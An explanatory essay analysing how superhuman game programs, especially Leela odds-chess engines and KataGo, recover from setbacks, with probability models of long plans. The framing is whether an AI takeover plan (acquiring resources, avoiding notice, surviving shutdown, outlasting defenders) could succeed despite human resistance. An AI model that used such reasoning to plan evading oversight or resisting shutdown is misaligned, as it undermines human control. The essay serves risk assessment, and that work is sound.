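# How superhuman game-playing programs recover from setbacks, and what that shows about the robustness of plans

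## The question and the games that bear on it

Computer programs match or beat the best humans at chess, Go, poker and several video games, and at chess and Go they are far better. People who argue about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often cite these programs as evidence about whether an AI system could carry out a long plan while humans tried to stop it. They usually have in mind a takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over human institutions against the will of the people who run them.

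An AI takeover seems to need many steps. The system might have to get money and computers, avoid notice, and survive attempts to switch it off. Some people expect at least one step to fail, and the plan to fail with it. Others answer that a capable planner can notice a failure and find another route, as game programs appear to do. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position to that of a chess amateur facing a grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal quotes and disputes Miles's conclusion that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal, also an amateur, beat the chess engine Stockfish in a game it started without its queen.

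A setback is an event that clearly lowers a player's chance of success, whether it comes from the player's own mistake, a good move by the opponent or bad luck. Recovery is a return to a position from which success is again likely. A fatal setback makes success impossible. All the programs discussed here play closed games, which have fixed, known rules, a defined end and no moves outside those rules. A takeover would be an open-world plan, one where nobody knows all the rules, actors and possible moves in advance. It is hard to judge how far evidence from closed games applies to open-world plans, and doing so first requires knowing what the programs do when they are in trouble.

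### Three ways to win

A program can build an excellent record by making so few mistakes that it is rarely in trouble, or by getting into trouble fairly often and recovering. It can also do so by following a brittle line, a course of play that wins only if the opponent behaves as expected, if no opponent has yet disrupted it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a phase of roughly this last sort in the training of a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Early versions favoured very quick, risky attacks, which dropped out after other versions learned to counter them.

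A win rate does not separate these cases, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a careful program falls behind in one game in 100 and loses that game. A resilient program falls behind in half its games but comes back to win 98% of those. A third program relies on a single trick, which one opponent in 100 knows how to counter. All three win 99% of their games. Against an opponent who can force a setback in every game, the careful program would lose every time, while the resilient one would still win 98% of its games if its recovery rate held. The third program would lose more often as more opponents learned the counter.

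Real win records also don't show how often a program recovered from a setback. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. The researchers grant that one such match does not prove a broad understanding of what human players might try, so they opened the program to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This is good evidence that most people could not exploit it at will, but we can't tell from it how many of the wins were comebacks. In 3,140 of the 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had begun. The win rate without those games is still about 99%, which has the same limitation.

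Simulated robots give a cleaner demonstration. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control bodies in a physics simulator, then had one agent take over a body from another partway through a run. The researchers drew the handover points from the first agent's most successful runs, so the positions were not hopeless. With a humanoid body, agents trained by one common method failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of handovers from other agents trained by the same method. The low failure rate in ordinary tests gave no reason to expect this. Each agent tended to balance by holding its upper body in its own particular posture, and after a handover it had to return to that posture from another agent's. With a four-legged body, the same method failed in only about 4% of handovers. A handover also isn't quite a setback, because the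 body is in a good position, though an unfamiliar one.

So the useful evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as games that the program starts from behind. Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving odds, which means removing a piece from the stronger side before the first move. Every game then begins with a setback of known size, and one can count how often the program recovers. That rate depends on the opponent, though. A program may come back from a missing rook only because humans make mistakes, and it might lose from the same position against perfect play.

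A setback in the middle of an ordinary game bears more directly on the argument about long plans, because the trouble arises from play. Such games are rarest for the strongest programs. They are also unrepresentative, because when a program that beats nearly everyone falls behind, its opponent is likely to be exceptional or to have found a weakness in the program.

Finding brittle lines requires an opponent that searches for them. An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one particular program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such players against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they lose to human amateurs. This weakness had not shown up in KataGo's games against strong players. Such a search can prove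 that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, one may still be there. It gives a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much a perfect counter-strategy could win against a given strategy beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock is as exploitable as possible, while choosing uniformly at random is not exploitable at all.

### The five games

What it means to be behind varies from game to game, and so does how much a comeback proves.

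In chess, both players see the whole board and luck plays no part. Being behind usually means having less material, which players count in points: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Trading pieces tends to increase the leader's relative advantage. By titotal's count, a player whose opponent starts without a queen has 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, a 50% advantage.

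Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and the margin does not matter. Go too has no hidden information and no chance. A player is behind when they are likely to finish with the lower count. Being ahead does little to help a player extend the lead, because territory does not produce new stones, but losing one large group can decide the game.

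In no-limit poker, players hold private cards and may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Chance plays a large part, since a player can bet well with the better hand and still lose to the next card. In a tournament, having few chips puts a player at a disadvantage in later hands. But in the best-known matches between programs and professionals, the organisers reset the stacks before every hand, so a loss did not make the next hand harder.

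StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who gather resources with worker units, build armies and fight. A game can last up to an hour. The player with the smaller economy or army is behind, and leads grow because extra workers gather the resources to build still more workers. Chance matters little, but each player has to send scouts to learn what the other is doing. DeepMind compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

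In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base, over about 45 minutes. Teams see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and a few events have random outcomes. A team is behind when it has less gold and weaker heroes, and gold makes heroes stronger, which helps a team win more gold. *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward for killing a monster called Roshan can let the weaker team come back. The paper studies how large such a reward should be to keep an audience surprised, and finds that it should grow with the difference in strength between the teams. A program's comeback at Dota 2 may be partly due to the game's design, because the makers of a spectator game have a reason to keep comebacks possible, whereas nobody designs a real conflict to allow them.

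### How the programs learn, and how people measure them

Most of these programs learned at least partly by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and training strengthens whatever led to wins. If one copy keeps winning with an early raid, training pushes the others to learn a defence, and the raid stops working. A program that trains only against its newest copy can go in circles, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, but a weakness that no copy attacks can remain.

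Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. It can show, for example, that capturing a pawn would allow a reply that takes the queen. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,200 combinations of one move and one reply, and more than 40,000 with one further move, so no program can follow every possibility for long. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves, and the search uses most of its visits (the positions it examines per move) on those. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with no search plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human. OpenAI Five picks each action directly from its network's output, without tree search.

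The same KataGo network also produces a win estimate, which is its predicted chance of winning from the current position. If similar positions led to wins in 70 of 100 self-play games, the estimate should be near 70%. If it drops to 30% two moves later, an observer can mark that point as a setback. These estimates come from games between equals, so a chess engine that has lost a rook may correctly give itself almost no chance against a copy of itself and still beat most humans. The estimate can also be wrong, especially in positions that self-play seldom reaches.

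Elo ratings put players' strength on a common scale. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91%. titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, faced a version of Stockfish rated about 3549. The formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million if both sides started with all their pieces, though it is crude for gaps this large. A performance rating is the rating implied by a player's results, so someone who scores 50% against opponents rated 2400 has a performance rating of 2400. The Dota 2 researchers used a different scale, TrueSkill, on which a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

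KataGo beats professionals, the adversarial programs trained by Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, and amateurs, who lose to professionals, beat those programs. No set of ratings can fit all of these results, because a rating is a single number and can only rank players from weaker to stronger.

### The programs

These are the programs that supply most of the evidence, in order of date:

- March 2016: AlphaGo, from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by 4 games to 1.
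- January 2017: Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker.
- December 2018: AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, beat the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0.
- April 2019: OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0.
- July 2019: Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announced Pluribus, which had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit poker.
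- 2019 onwards: KataGo, an open-source Go program begun by David Wu.
- 2024 onwards: special versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero that give odds to strong human players.

Most of the matches date from 2016 to 2019, and work on several of the programs stopped soon afterwards. OpenAI ended OpenAI Five's training run nine days after the match with OG. The Leela odds programs are still improving. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that a new search method added about 150 Elo points against humans online. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) counts more than a million odds games by December 2025 and predicts much faster progress than is possible in standard chess. In a later challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The team offered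 $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, won the prize.

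## How the ability to recover changes the odds of a long plan

People who expect a long plan to fail somewhere are relying, knowingly or not, on a simple formula. If a plan has *N* steps, each step succeeds with chance *p*, and a single failure ends the plan, then the plan succeeds with chance *p*^*N*. With ten steps at 90% each, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time.

A plan's chance of success is very sensitive to *p*, the chance of getting each step right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) study how many steps language models can carry out without a mistake. They calculate that the chance of success falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 7 steps when *p* is 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A tiny improvement at each step can therefore make a plan ten times as long feasible. The calculation assumes that *p* is the same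 at every step, whatever happened before, and that nobody corrects an error.

Real steps are often not independent, so the formula can give odds that are too high or too low. AI agents doing software engineering got 40.4% of steps wrong right after a wrong step but only 3.0% after a correct one, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Dependence can also help a plan. If a single ability decides all ten steps, so that a system either passes them all or fails them all, the plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a related mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, someone who refuses to give any stage a high probability can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A system that has already passed nine obstacles is probably capable,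 so its chance of passing the tenth should be higher than it looked at the start.

The odds also depend on what counts as a step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others that language models must fail at long outputs. If 1% of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) are wrong, an output of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37% of the time. The paper replies that models often correct themselves, and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Doubling the length of a plan by adding routine steps likewise adds little risk.

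### When some failures allow another try

Suppose now that only a share *f* of failures is fatal, and that after any other failure the planner can try the same step again. Let *s* be the chance of eventually passing the step. The planner passes at the first try with chance *p*. With chance (1−*p*)(1−*f*) it fails but survives, and is then back where it started, again with chance *s* of passing. So *s* = *p* + (1−*p*)(1−*f*)*s*, which rearranges to

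*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1−*p*)*f*)

If *p* is 90% and one failure in five is fatal, the planner's chance of passing each step is 0.9/0.92, or about 98%. Its chance of completing ten steps is then 80%, compared with 35% if every failure were fatal. If *p* is 50% and one failure in five is still fatal, the planner has an 83% chance of passing each step and a 16% chance of completing all ten, compared with 0.1% if every failure were fatal.

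For a plan of a given length, the chance of success depends only on the product of *f* and the ratio of failures to successes, (1−*p*)/*p*. A planner that fails half its tries, with one in 45 of those failures fatal, does exactly as well as a planner that succeeds on 90% of its tries, with one in five failures fatal. The failure rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a long plan. Recovery slows the fall in the odds as a plan gets longer, but doesn't stop it. Either planner completes a 100-step plan just 11% of the time.

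This all assumes that each try succeeds or fails independently of earlier tries. Suppose instead that a method always works on 90% of steps and never works on the other 10%. Its success rate is still 90%, but retrying is useless, and a plan of ten randomly chosen steps succeeds about 35% of the time, no matter how few failures are fatal. A program that repeats a move that just failed has the same problem, and can benefit from another try only by changing its approach.

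The formula also leaves out the time that retries take. If no failure is fatal, a planner with a 50% chance at each try will eventually complete ten steps. With a limit of 15 tries in total, the planner completes them 15% of the time, and with 20 tries, 59% of the time. A failure may also destroy earlier progress. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts and face a 1% chance of interruption with each part they add. The first watchmaker's unfinished watch falls to pieces at any interruption, so only about 4 attempts in 100,000 produce a watch. The second builds stable units of ten parts, completes nine in ten of them without interruption, and loses only a few minutes' work when interrupted. The first goes out of business, even though no interruption is fatal. Simon estimated that the first watchmaker would need about 4,000 times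 as long per watch. The correct figure is nearer 2,000, and notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with finding the error.

Finally, the formula leaves out opponents who learn from failed attempts. Suppose the first try at each step has a 50% chance of success, and each failure alerts a defender who halves the chance for the next try at that step. If one failure in five is fatal, the planner's chance of passing a step falls from 83% to 65%, and its chance of passing ten steps falls from 16% to 1.3%. If the defender stayed alert at later steps, the chance of passing all ten would be lower still. The planner can also learn from failures, which raises its chances, so the outcome depends a good deal on which side learns faster.

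### Winning by small gains

Many contests don't divide neatly into steps that a player passes or fails. In StarCraft II, each side gains and loses ground many times before anyone wins. The standard model for this is gambler's ruin, a walk between ruin at one end and victory at the other. Each exchange moves the player one unit towards victory with chance *p* or one unit towards ruin with chance *q* = 1−*p*. If the player starts *i* units from ruin and the ends are *N* units apart, the chance of victory is

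(1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*)

or simply *i*/*N* when the exchanges are even. Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, gives the full derivation, which starts like the one above by asking what happens after the first exchange. With ends ten units apart, the chances of victory are:

| Chance of winning each exchange | Starting 2 units from ruin | Starting 5 units from ruin | Starting 8 units from ruin |
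| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 8% | 27% | 62% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 55% | 38% | 73% | 92% |
| 60% | 57% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 82% | 99% | 99.9% |

A player who wins 55% of exchanges is a clear favourite when starting from the middle but an underdog when two units from ruin. To have an even chance from there, the player would have to win about 58% of exchanges.

In this model, a player recovers from a loss with the same edge that builds a lead, so recovery is not a separate skill. The model also predicts how often comebacks should appear in a player's record. A player who starts in the middle and has a 55% chance of winning each unit falls to two units from ruin in 43% of contests and goes on to win 38% of those. Such comebacks make up 23% of the player's wins. At 70%, the player falls that far in only 8% of contests but wins 82% of those, and comebacks make up 6% of wins. A very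 strong program may therefore show few comebacks even though it is good at them.

A player with a small edge can be as likely to win as one with a large edge, if the first has a big enough reserve. The three players below all start halfway between ruin and victory and have the same 88% chance of winning. The last column shows their chances when every exchange also carries a 1% risk of immediate ruin.

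| Chance of winning each exchange | Units between the ends | Average length in exchanges | Chance of victory | With 1% risk of sudden ruin per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 19 | 88% | 74% |
| 55% | 20 | 76 | 88% | 46% |
| 51% | 100 | about 1,900 | 88% | 0.2% |

Slow accumulation is thus very safe against ordinary losses, but because it takes so long, it is very exposed to any single event that can end the contest. For the same reason, a plan with no end point depends heavily on its starting reserve. A player who wins 55% of exchanges and has to keep going forever has a 33% chance of avoiding ruin when starting with two units, 87% with ten and 98% with twenty.

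Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same mathematics in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. At each move it sampled answers from a language model until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a sample is right with chance *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with chance 1/(1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)^*k*), which is the gambler's ruin formula for a gambler who starts midway between ruin and the target. With samples that are right 99% of the time and a margin of four votes, the formula gives a 99% chance of a million moves without an error. The plain chain formula, with one sample per move, gives practically zero. A wrong vote wastes only a little computing, because no disk moves until the vote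 is over. Reliability is harder to achieve when someone has to act to find out whether an idea works.

The walk also keeps the edge constant at every score, but in several of these games the side that is ahead can extend its lead more easily. If a player wins 60% of exchanges from the midpoint upwards but only 45% below it, the chance of victory drops from 88% to 67% from the middle and from 57% to 19% from two units. So a program's results from level positions may be a poor guide to its results from bad ones.

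### Lost positions and the opponent's mistakes

The absence of chance and hidden information in chess and Go puts a limit on what any plan can achieve. In a finite game of this kind, every position has a definite result under perfect play, which is either a win for one side or a draw. If the position is a loss, no move can rescue it against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Every comeback from a theoretically lost position therefore requires at least one error by the opponent. (Poker is different, since the cards can rescue a player whose opponent did nothing wrong, though luck largely evens out over many hands.)

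*Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how language models improve with experience, describes a model that wrote its own chess engine and tested it against a weakened Stockfish. After one game reached the move limit and counted as a loss, the model changed the engine to value a draw more highly as the limit approached. In a later game, this change kept the engine in the game until Stockfish blundered on move 124. The engine needed that blunder to win, and it gave checkmate on move 136.

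But opponents don't make errors at a fixed rate, and a player who is behind can influence how many they make. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) examined millions of chess positions with at most six pieces on the board, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They called a move a blunder if it worsened the result that the player could have forced. By this definition nobody can blunder in a lost position, since the result is already as bad as it can be. Under perfect play, the losing side therefore has no reason to prefer one move over another. In practice the moves differ a great deal, because some are harder for the opponent to answer correctly.

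Anderson and colleagues found that chess players' error rates depended more on the difficulty of the position than on the players' skill. They measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. The tournament players' error rates roughly fit a model in which each sound move is 100 times as likely to be played as each blunder. The model gives an error rate of about 1% when half the moves are blunders and 8% when 90% are.

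With those rates, the chain formula gives a rough estimate of how often a winning player who needs 20 sound moves in a row will make them all. The player succeeds 82% of the time if half the moves in each position are blunders, but only 18% of the time if nine in ten are. The rates come from simple endgames, and few real games would be so dangerous for 20 moves running. Still, a program that can steer a lost game towards dangerous positions has a real chance against a very strong human, though it might have almost none against another engine.

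A comeback therefore reflects the gap in skill between the players as well as the soundness of the plan. The fatal share *f* also depends on more than the setback itself.

### Draws in chess and the half point in Go

Chess players generally believe that the starting position is a draw under perfect play, though nobody has proved it. A wide range of positions that are somewhat worse for one side are also drawn, so a player who makes a small error can usually still draw by defending well afterwards. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the top engines. Even a clearly stronger side often cannot win. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts. Its score of 64% corresponds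 to a lead of only about 100 Elo points.

Go has no such band of drawn positions under the usual rules. White receives a bonus called komi for moving second, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tied score. So, apart from rare endless repetitions, every position is a win for one side with perfect play. If the winning margin with perfect play is half a point, a one-point error by the leader turns the win into a loss. A leader who is 20 points ahead can make many such errors and still win.

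A Go player who is half a point behind is theoretically lost but can win if the opponent makes one tiny error, and a strong program can expect plenty of those from humans. A chess position has to be quite bad before it is lost at all. Winning from there also requires larger mistakes from the opponent, enough to turn a loss into a draw and then a draw into a win, although one large blunder can do both. Counting comebacks without considering how far behind the player was would therefore make Go programs look more resilient than chess programs because of how the games are scored.

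### What the games have to show

To estimate odds with these models, we need to know how often setbacks happen and what fraction of them are fatal against opponents of a given strength. Handicap games, and games in which a program's estimate of its chance of winning fell sharply, can provide some data on both.

The share of errors that prove fatal also depends partly on whether the program notices and corrects a setback before it does lasting damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this with made-up rates. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never corrected, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 5% chance of recovering at each step, recovery is as likely as failure to come first, so half of all errors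 are fatal and about 31% of runs survive. With a 25% chance of recovering, one error in six is fatal and about 64% of runs survive, even though a sound run's chance of picking up an error is still 3% per step.

Some systems are bad at noticing their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to review 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They found evidence against the error before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. KataGo's win estimate gives it an advantage, but only if the estimate falls while KataGo still has time to change its plan.

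## Chess engines that start with missing pieces

Odds chess comes close to a controlled experiment on recovery. The missing piece sets the size of the setback, the opponents have known ratings, and one program can play hundreds of people from the same position. An engine missing a knight, rook or queen would almost certainly lose against perfect play, so it wins or draws only when its opponent makes mistakes.

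### An amateur against Stockfish

In an experiment, titotal played against Stockfish 14 at its highest level on Lichess, a free chess site, where the engine had one second per move. Stockfish won only one game in ten without its queen, and two of the first four without its two bishops. When Stockfish lacked only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a first win, a win rate of about 2%. When Stockfish lacked only a knight, titotal had no chance.

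Two bishops are worth six points and a rook five, so the point count hardly explains the gap between 50% and 2%, even allowing for the small number of games. titotal's explanation is that a rook stays in the corner for much of the game and matters most near the end. During the opening, Stockfish can play almost as if nothing were missing, and it wins back material before the extra rook comes into play.

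One of titotal's losses to Stockfish shows how a player can lose a large lead. titotal began five points ahead and later led by three, with a rook against a knight and an extra pawn. The position still looked easily winning, but four of the five rook moves covered in titotal's analysis were mistakes. On two squares, a knight could attack the rook and king at the same time and win the rook in exchange for itself. titotal saw that trap and chose a third square, but Stockfish then gave check with the knight, driving the king to a square where a bishop could attack both king and rook. A fourth square would have left the rook shut in and useless. Exchanging the rook for a knight or bishop would have reduced the lead by two points, leaving at most one against an engine rated about 2,400 points higher.

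When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal used a simple method of keeping every piece protected and trading whenever possible. Stockfish still set traps, and sometimes won a pawn or a piece with them. But it needed pieces to set those traps, and the trades left it with too few before it had won back enough material.

Stockfish was not built to play with a piece missing. Like other ordinary engines, it looks for the move that does best against the best reply, so it treats a trap that would catch nine amateurs in ten as a bad move if there is one good answer. An early version of the Leela odds program shows how much this matters. In early 2024, Lc0, the project that develops Leela, estimated that its first queen-odds version played at about 1800 on Lichess's scale for games of moderate length. titotal's rating on that scale was 1600, so the Elo formula gives Leela an expected score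 of about 76% against titotal, compared with the roughly 10% that Stockfish managed with the same piece missing. titotal may have had more time to think than Leela's opponents did, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Building an engine to play from behind

The neural network in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from each position. A new setting called contempt, described in July 2023 (Lc0, 2023), adjusts these predictions for the difference in strength between the players. Against an equally strong engine, an engine that is a knight down loses after nearly any move, so the predictions hardly distinguish one move from another. But if the opponent is weaker, a complicated position offers noticeably better chances than a simple one. The first public knight-odds program, released on Lichess that November (Lc0, 2023), searched as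 though Leela were rated 3300 and its opponent 2800.

The contempt setting worked only when the network evaluated the position accurately. In the first tests, Leela played reasonably with a rook and a knight missing, but badly with bishops missing, which was a smaller but stranger handicap. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and so neglected the pawns weakened by their absence.

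The developers dealt with this by training networks on handicap games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on home computers, and the developer Kolby Mcgowan describe the work in a forum thread, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman). In each training game, a Leela network starts with a piece missing against a network that imitates human play. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns how to play with the handicap as one colour and how humans play as the other. Training takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, but would take millions if the developers did not start from a strong existing network.

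The search itself was another obstacle. With ordinary tree search, Leela got better at queen odds as it examined more positions, but only up to a point, and then it got worse. *Search-contempt* measured this against a fixed opponent and compared it with a modified search:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
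| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Given enough time, ordinary search got worse because it found the answer to each of its own traps and stopped setting them. The modified search examines the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, then fixes the share of visits each reply gets, no matter how good or bad the reply turns out to be. Leela's own moves still get the full search.

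Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trap gives Leela a 60% chance of winning if the opponent makes the natural reply and 5% if the opponent finds the right one, while a quiet move gives 20%. If 80% of the early visits went to the natural reply and the rest to the right one, freezing that split gives the trap a value of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%, so Leela sets it. A long ordinary search would give almost all its visits to the right reply. The trap's value would then fall towards 5%, and Leela would play the quiet move.

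Each such trap is brittle because it depends on the opponent going wrong. But Leela can set one after another, and since it was already losing, a failed trap may do little harm. Mcgowan says that newer versions spend part of the search on ordinary play, to avoid blunders that come from relying too heavily on the frozen replies. The problem has not gone away completely, because a long enough search still leads Leela to reject its own traps. Another recent change, according to Leela Chess Zero, makes the program examine more positions once it is no longer objectively lost.

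Leela usually avoids even trades, which favour the side that is ahead. Kaufman (2025) argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that this is right against any opponent, human or machine. But Sadler (2024) shows in *GM David Navara* that Leela does trade when this removes an active enemy piece and leaves passive ones. It often gives up more pawns to gain space, then uses its remaining pawns to shut in the opponent's pieces. In one game, the opponent offered to return the extra piece for a pawn, but Leela declined because taking it would have weakened its control of the position.

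A game from January 2025 shows how even a one-queen lead can disappear in this way. Leela's opponent was a titled player with a very high Lichess rating, 3001, for games with one minute per side. Leela began nine points behind and, after losing a pawn, was ten behind on move 19. It then attacked a knight that had advanced into its position and took it on move 23. Next, one of Leela's knights attacked the queen and a rook at once, and Leela won the rook for the knight, which cut the deficit to five points. Leela gave up a pawn to open lines, then captured two bishops with its rooks on moves 28 and 29. Black's pawns could not recapture because moving them would have exposed the king. Black resigned on move 32, still one point ahead by the usual count, with Leela's rooks and bishops closing in.

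### Matches against masters and grandmasters

Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, followed by International Master and FIDE Master. Players write time limits as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move. A 3+2 game, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, is blitz, while a classical game at 90+30 can last several hours. Leela plays quickly at any time limit.

| Date | Opponent | Missing | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
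| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
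| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| February–December 2025 | Players in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| November 2025 | 1900–2463 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

The first and third rows are close to a before-and-after test of the network trained for the handicap. Navara played against an ordinary network with the contempt setting, and Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played against the trained one. In the 3+2 games, Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports one win, one draw and four losses for Leela against Navara, but six wins, four draws and no losses against Liang. The players differed in other ways, though. Navara had replayed more than 250 of Leela's games by hand and worked out rules such as exchanging queens, keeping positions quiet and watching the clock. A prepared opponent can apparently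 make it much harder for Leela to recover, at least without the trained network.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares the result of Lenderman's unofficial match on Lichess with that of Komodo, an older engine, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, then agreed to play Leela in eight classical games over three days. He won the first two games and the match by 4½ to 3½, according to Kaufman's account in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). After the first three games, the team let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000. Leela scored better after that, but five games are too few to show that the change was the reason. In the last game, it drew from a losing endgame.

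Nakamura's and Caruana's knight-odds results were not unusual for top players. Players in the world top 50 had won none of their 80 blitz games against the version of Leela that beat Nakamura, and had scored only 4%, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). Nakamura did better at rook odds, partly because Leela gave up the first move as well as the rook in eight of the 14 games.

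The best test so far is the event in Jerusalem in November 2025. Nineteen players met at a chess club, where the organisers could guard against computer help, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Most used real boards and entered each move online once they were sure of it. Leela ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at a time. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, 31 of the 38 games were at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. The uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 2220 to 2460. Against titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2417.

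In the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, Leela used a network made for rook odds and scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. The organisers then added one second per move. Jeffery Xiong still had a losing record on the first day, but finished ahead, 20 to 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss by the International Master Felix Xie. According to Leela Chess Zero, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often headed for closed positions, with the pawns locked together, where the opponent could make progress only by giving back material. Many players reached an endgame only one piece ahead and then failed to win it.

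A similar challenge with two missing knights opened on 21 March 2026, with three minutes per side and no added time. To win the prize, a player had to lead overall with at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that only someone at the level of the world's best blitz players would manage it.

### How much each missing piece costs

The usual point values suit endgames better than the opening. From the results of the odds games, Kaufman estimates the cost of starting without each piece, taking the pawn in front of the king's bishop as one point:

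| Missing piece | Usual value | Kaufman's estimate at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 8 |

The lower value for the rook is consistent with titotal's trouble using one. But a missing piece isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. It matters less against a weaker opponent, who is more likely to give the advantage back. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, puts a knight at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near International Master level, about 600 when that player is rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds.

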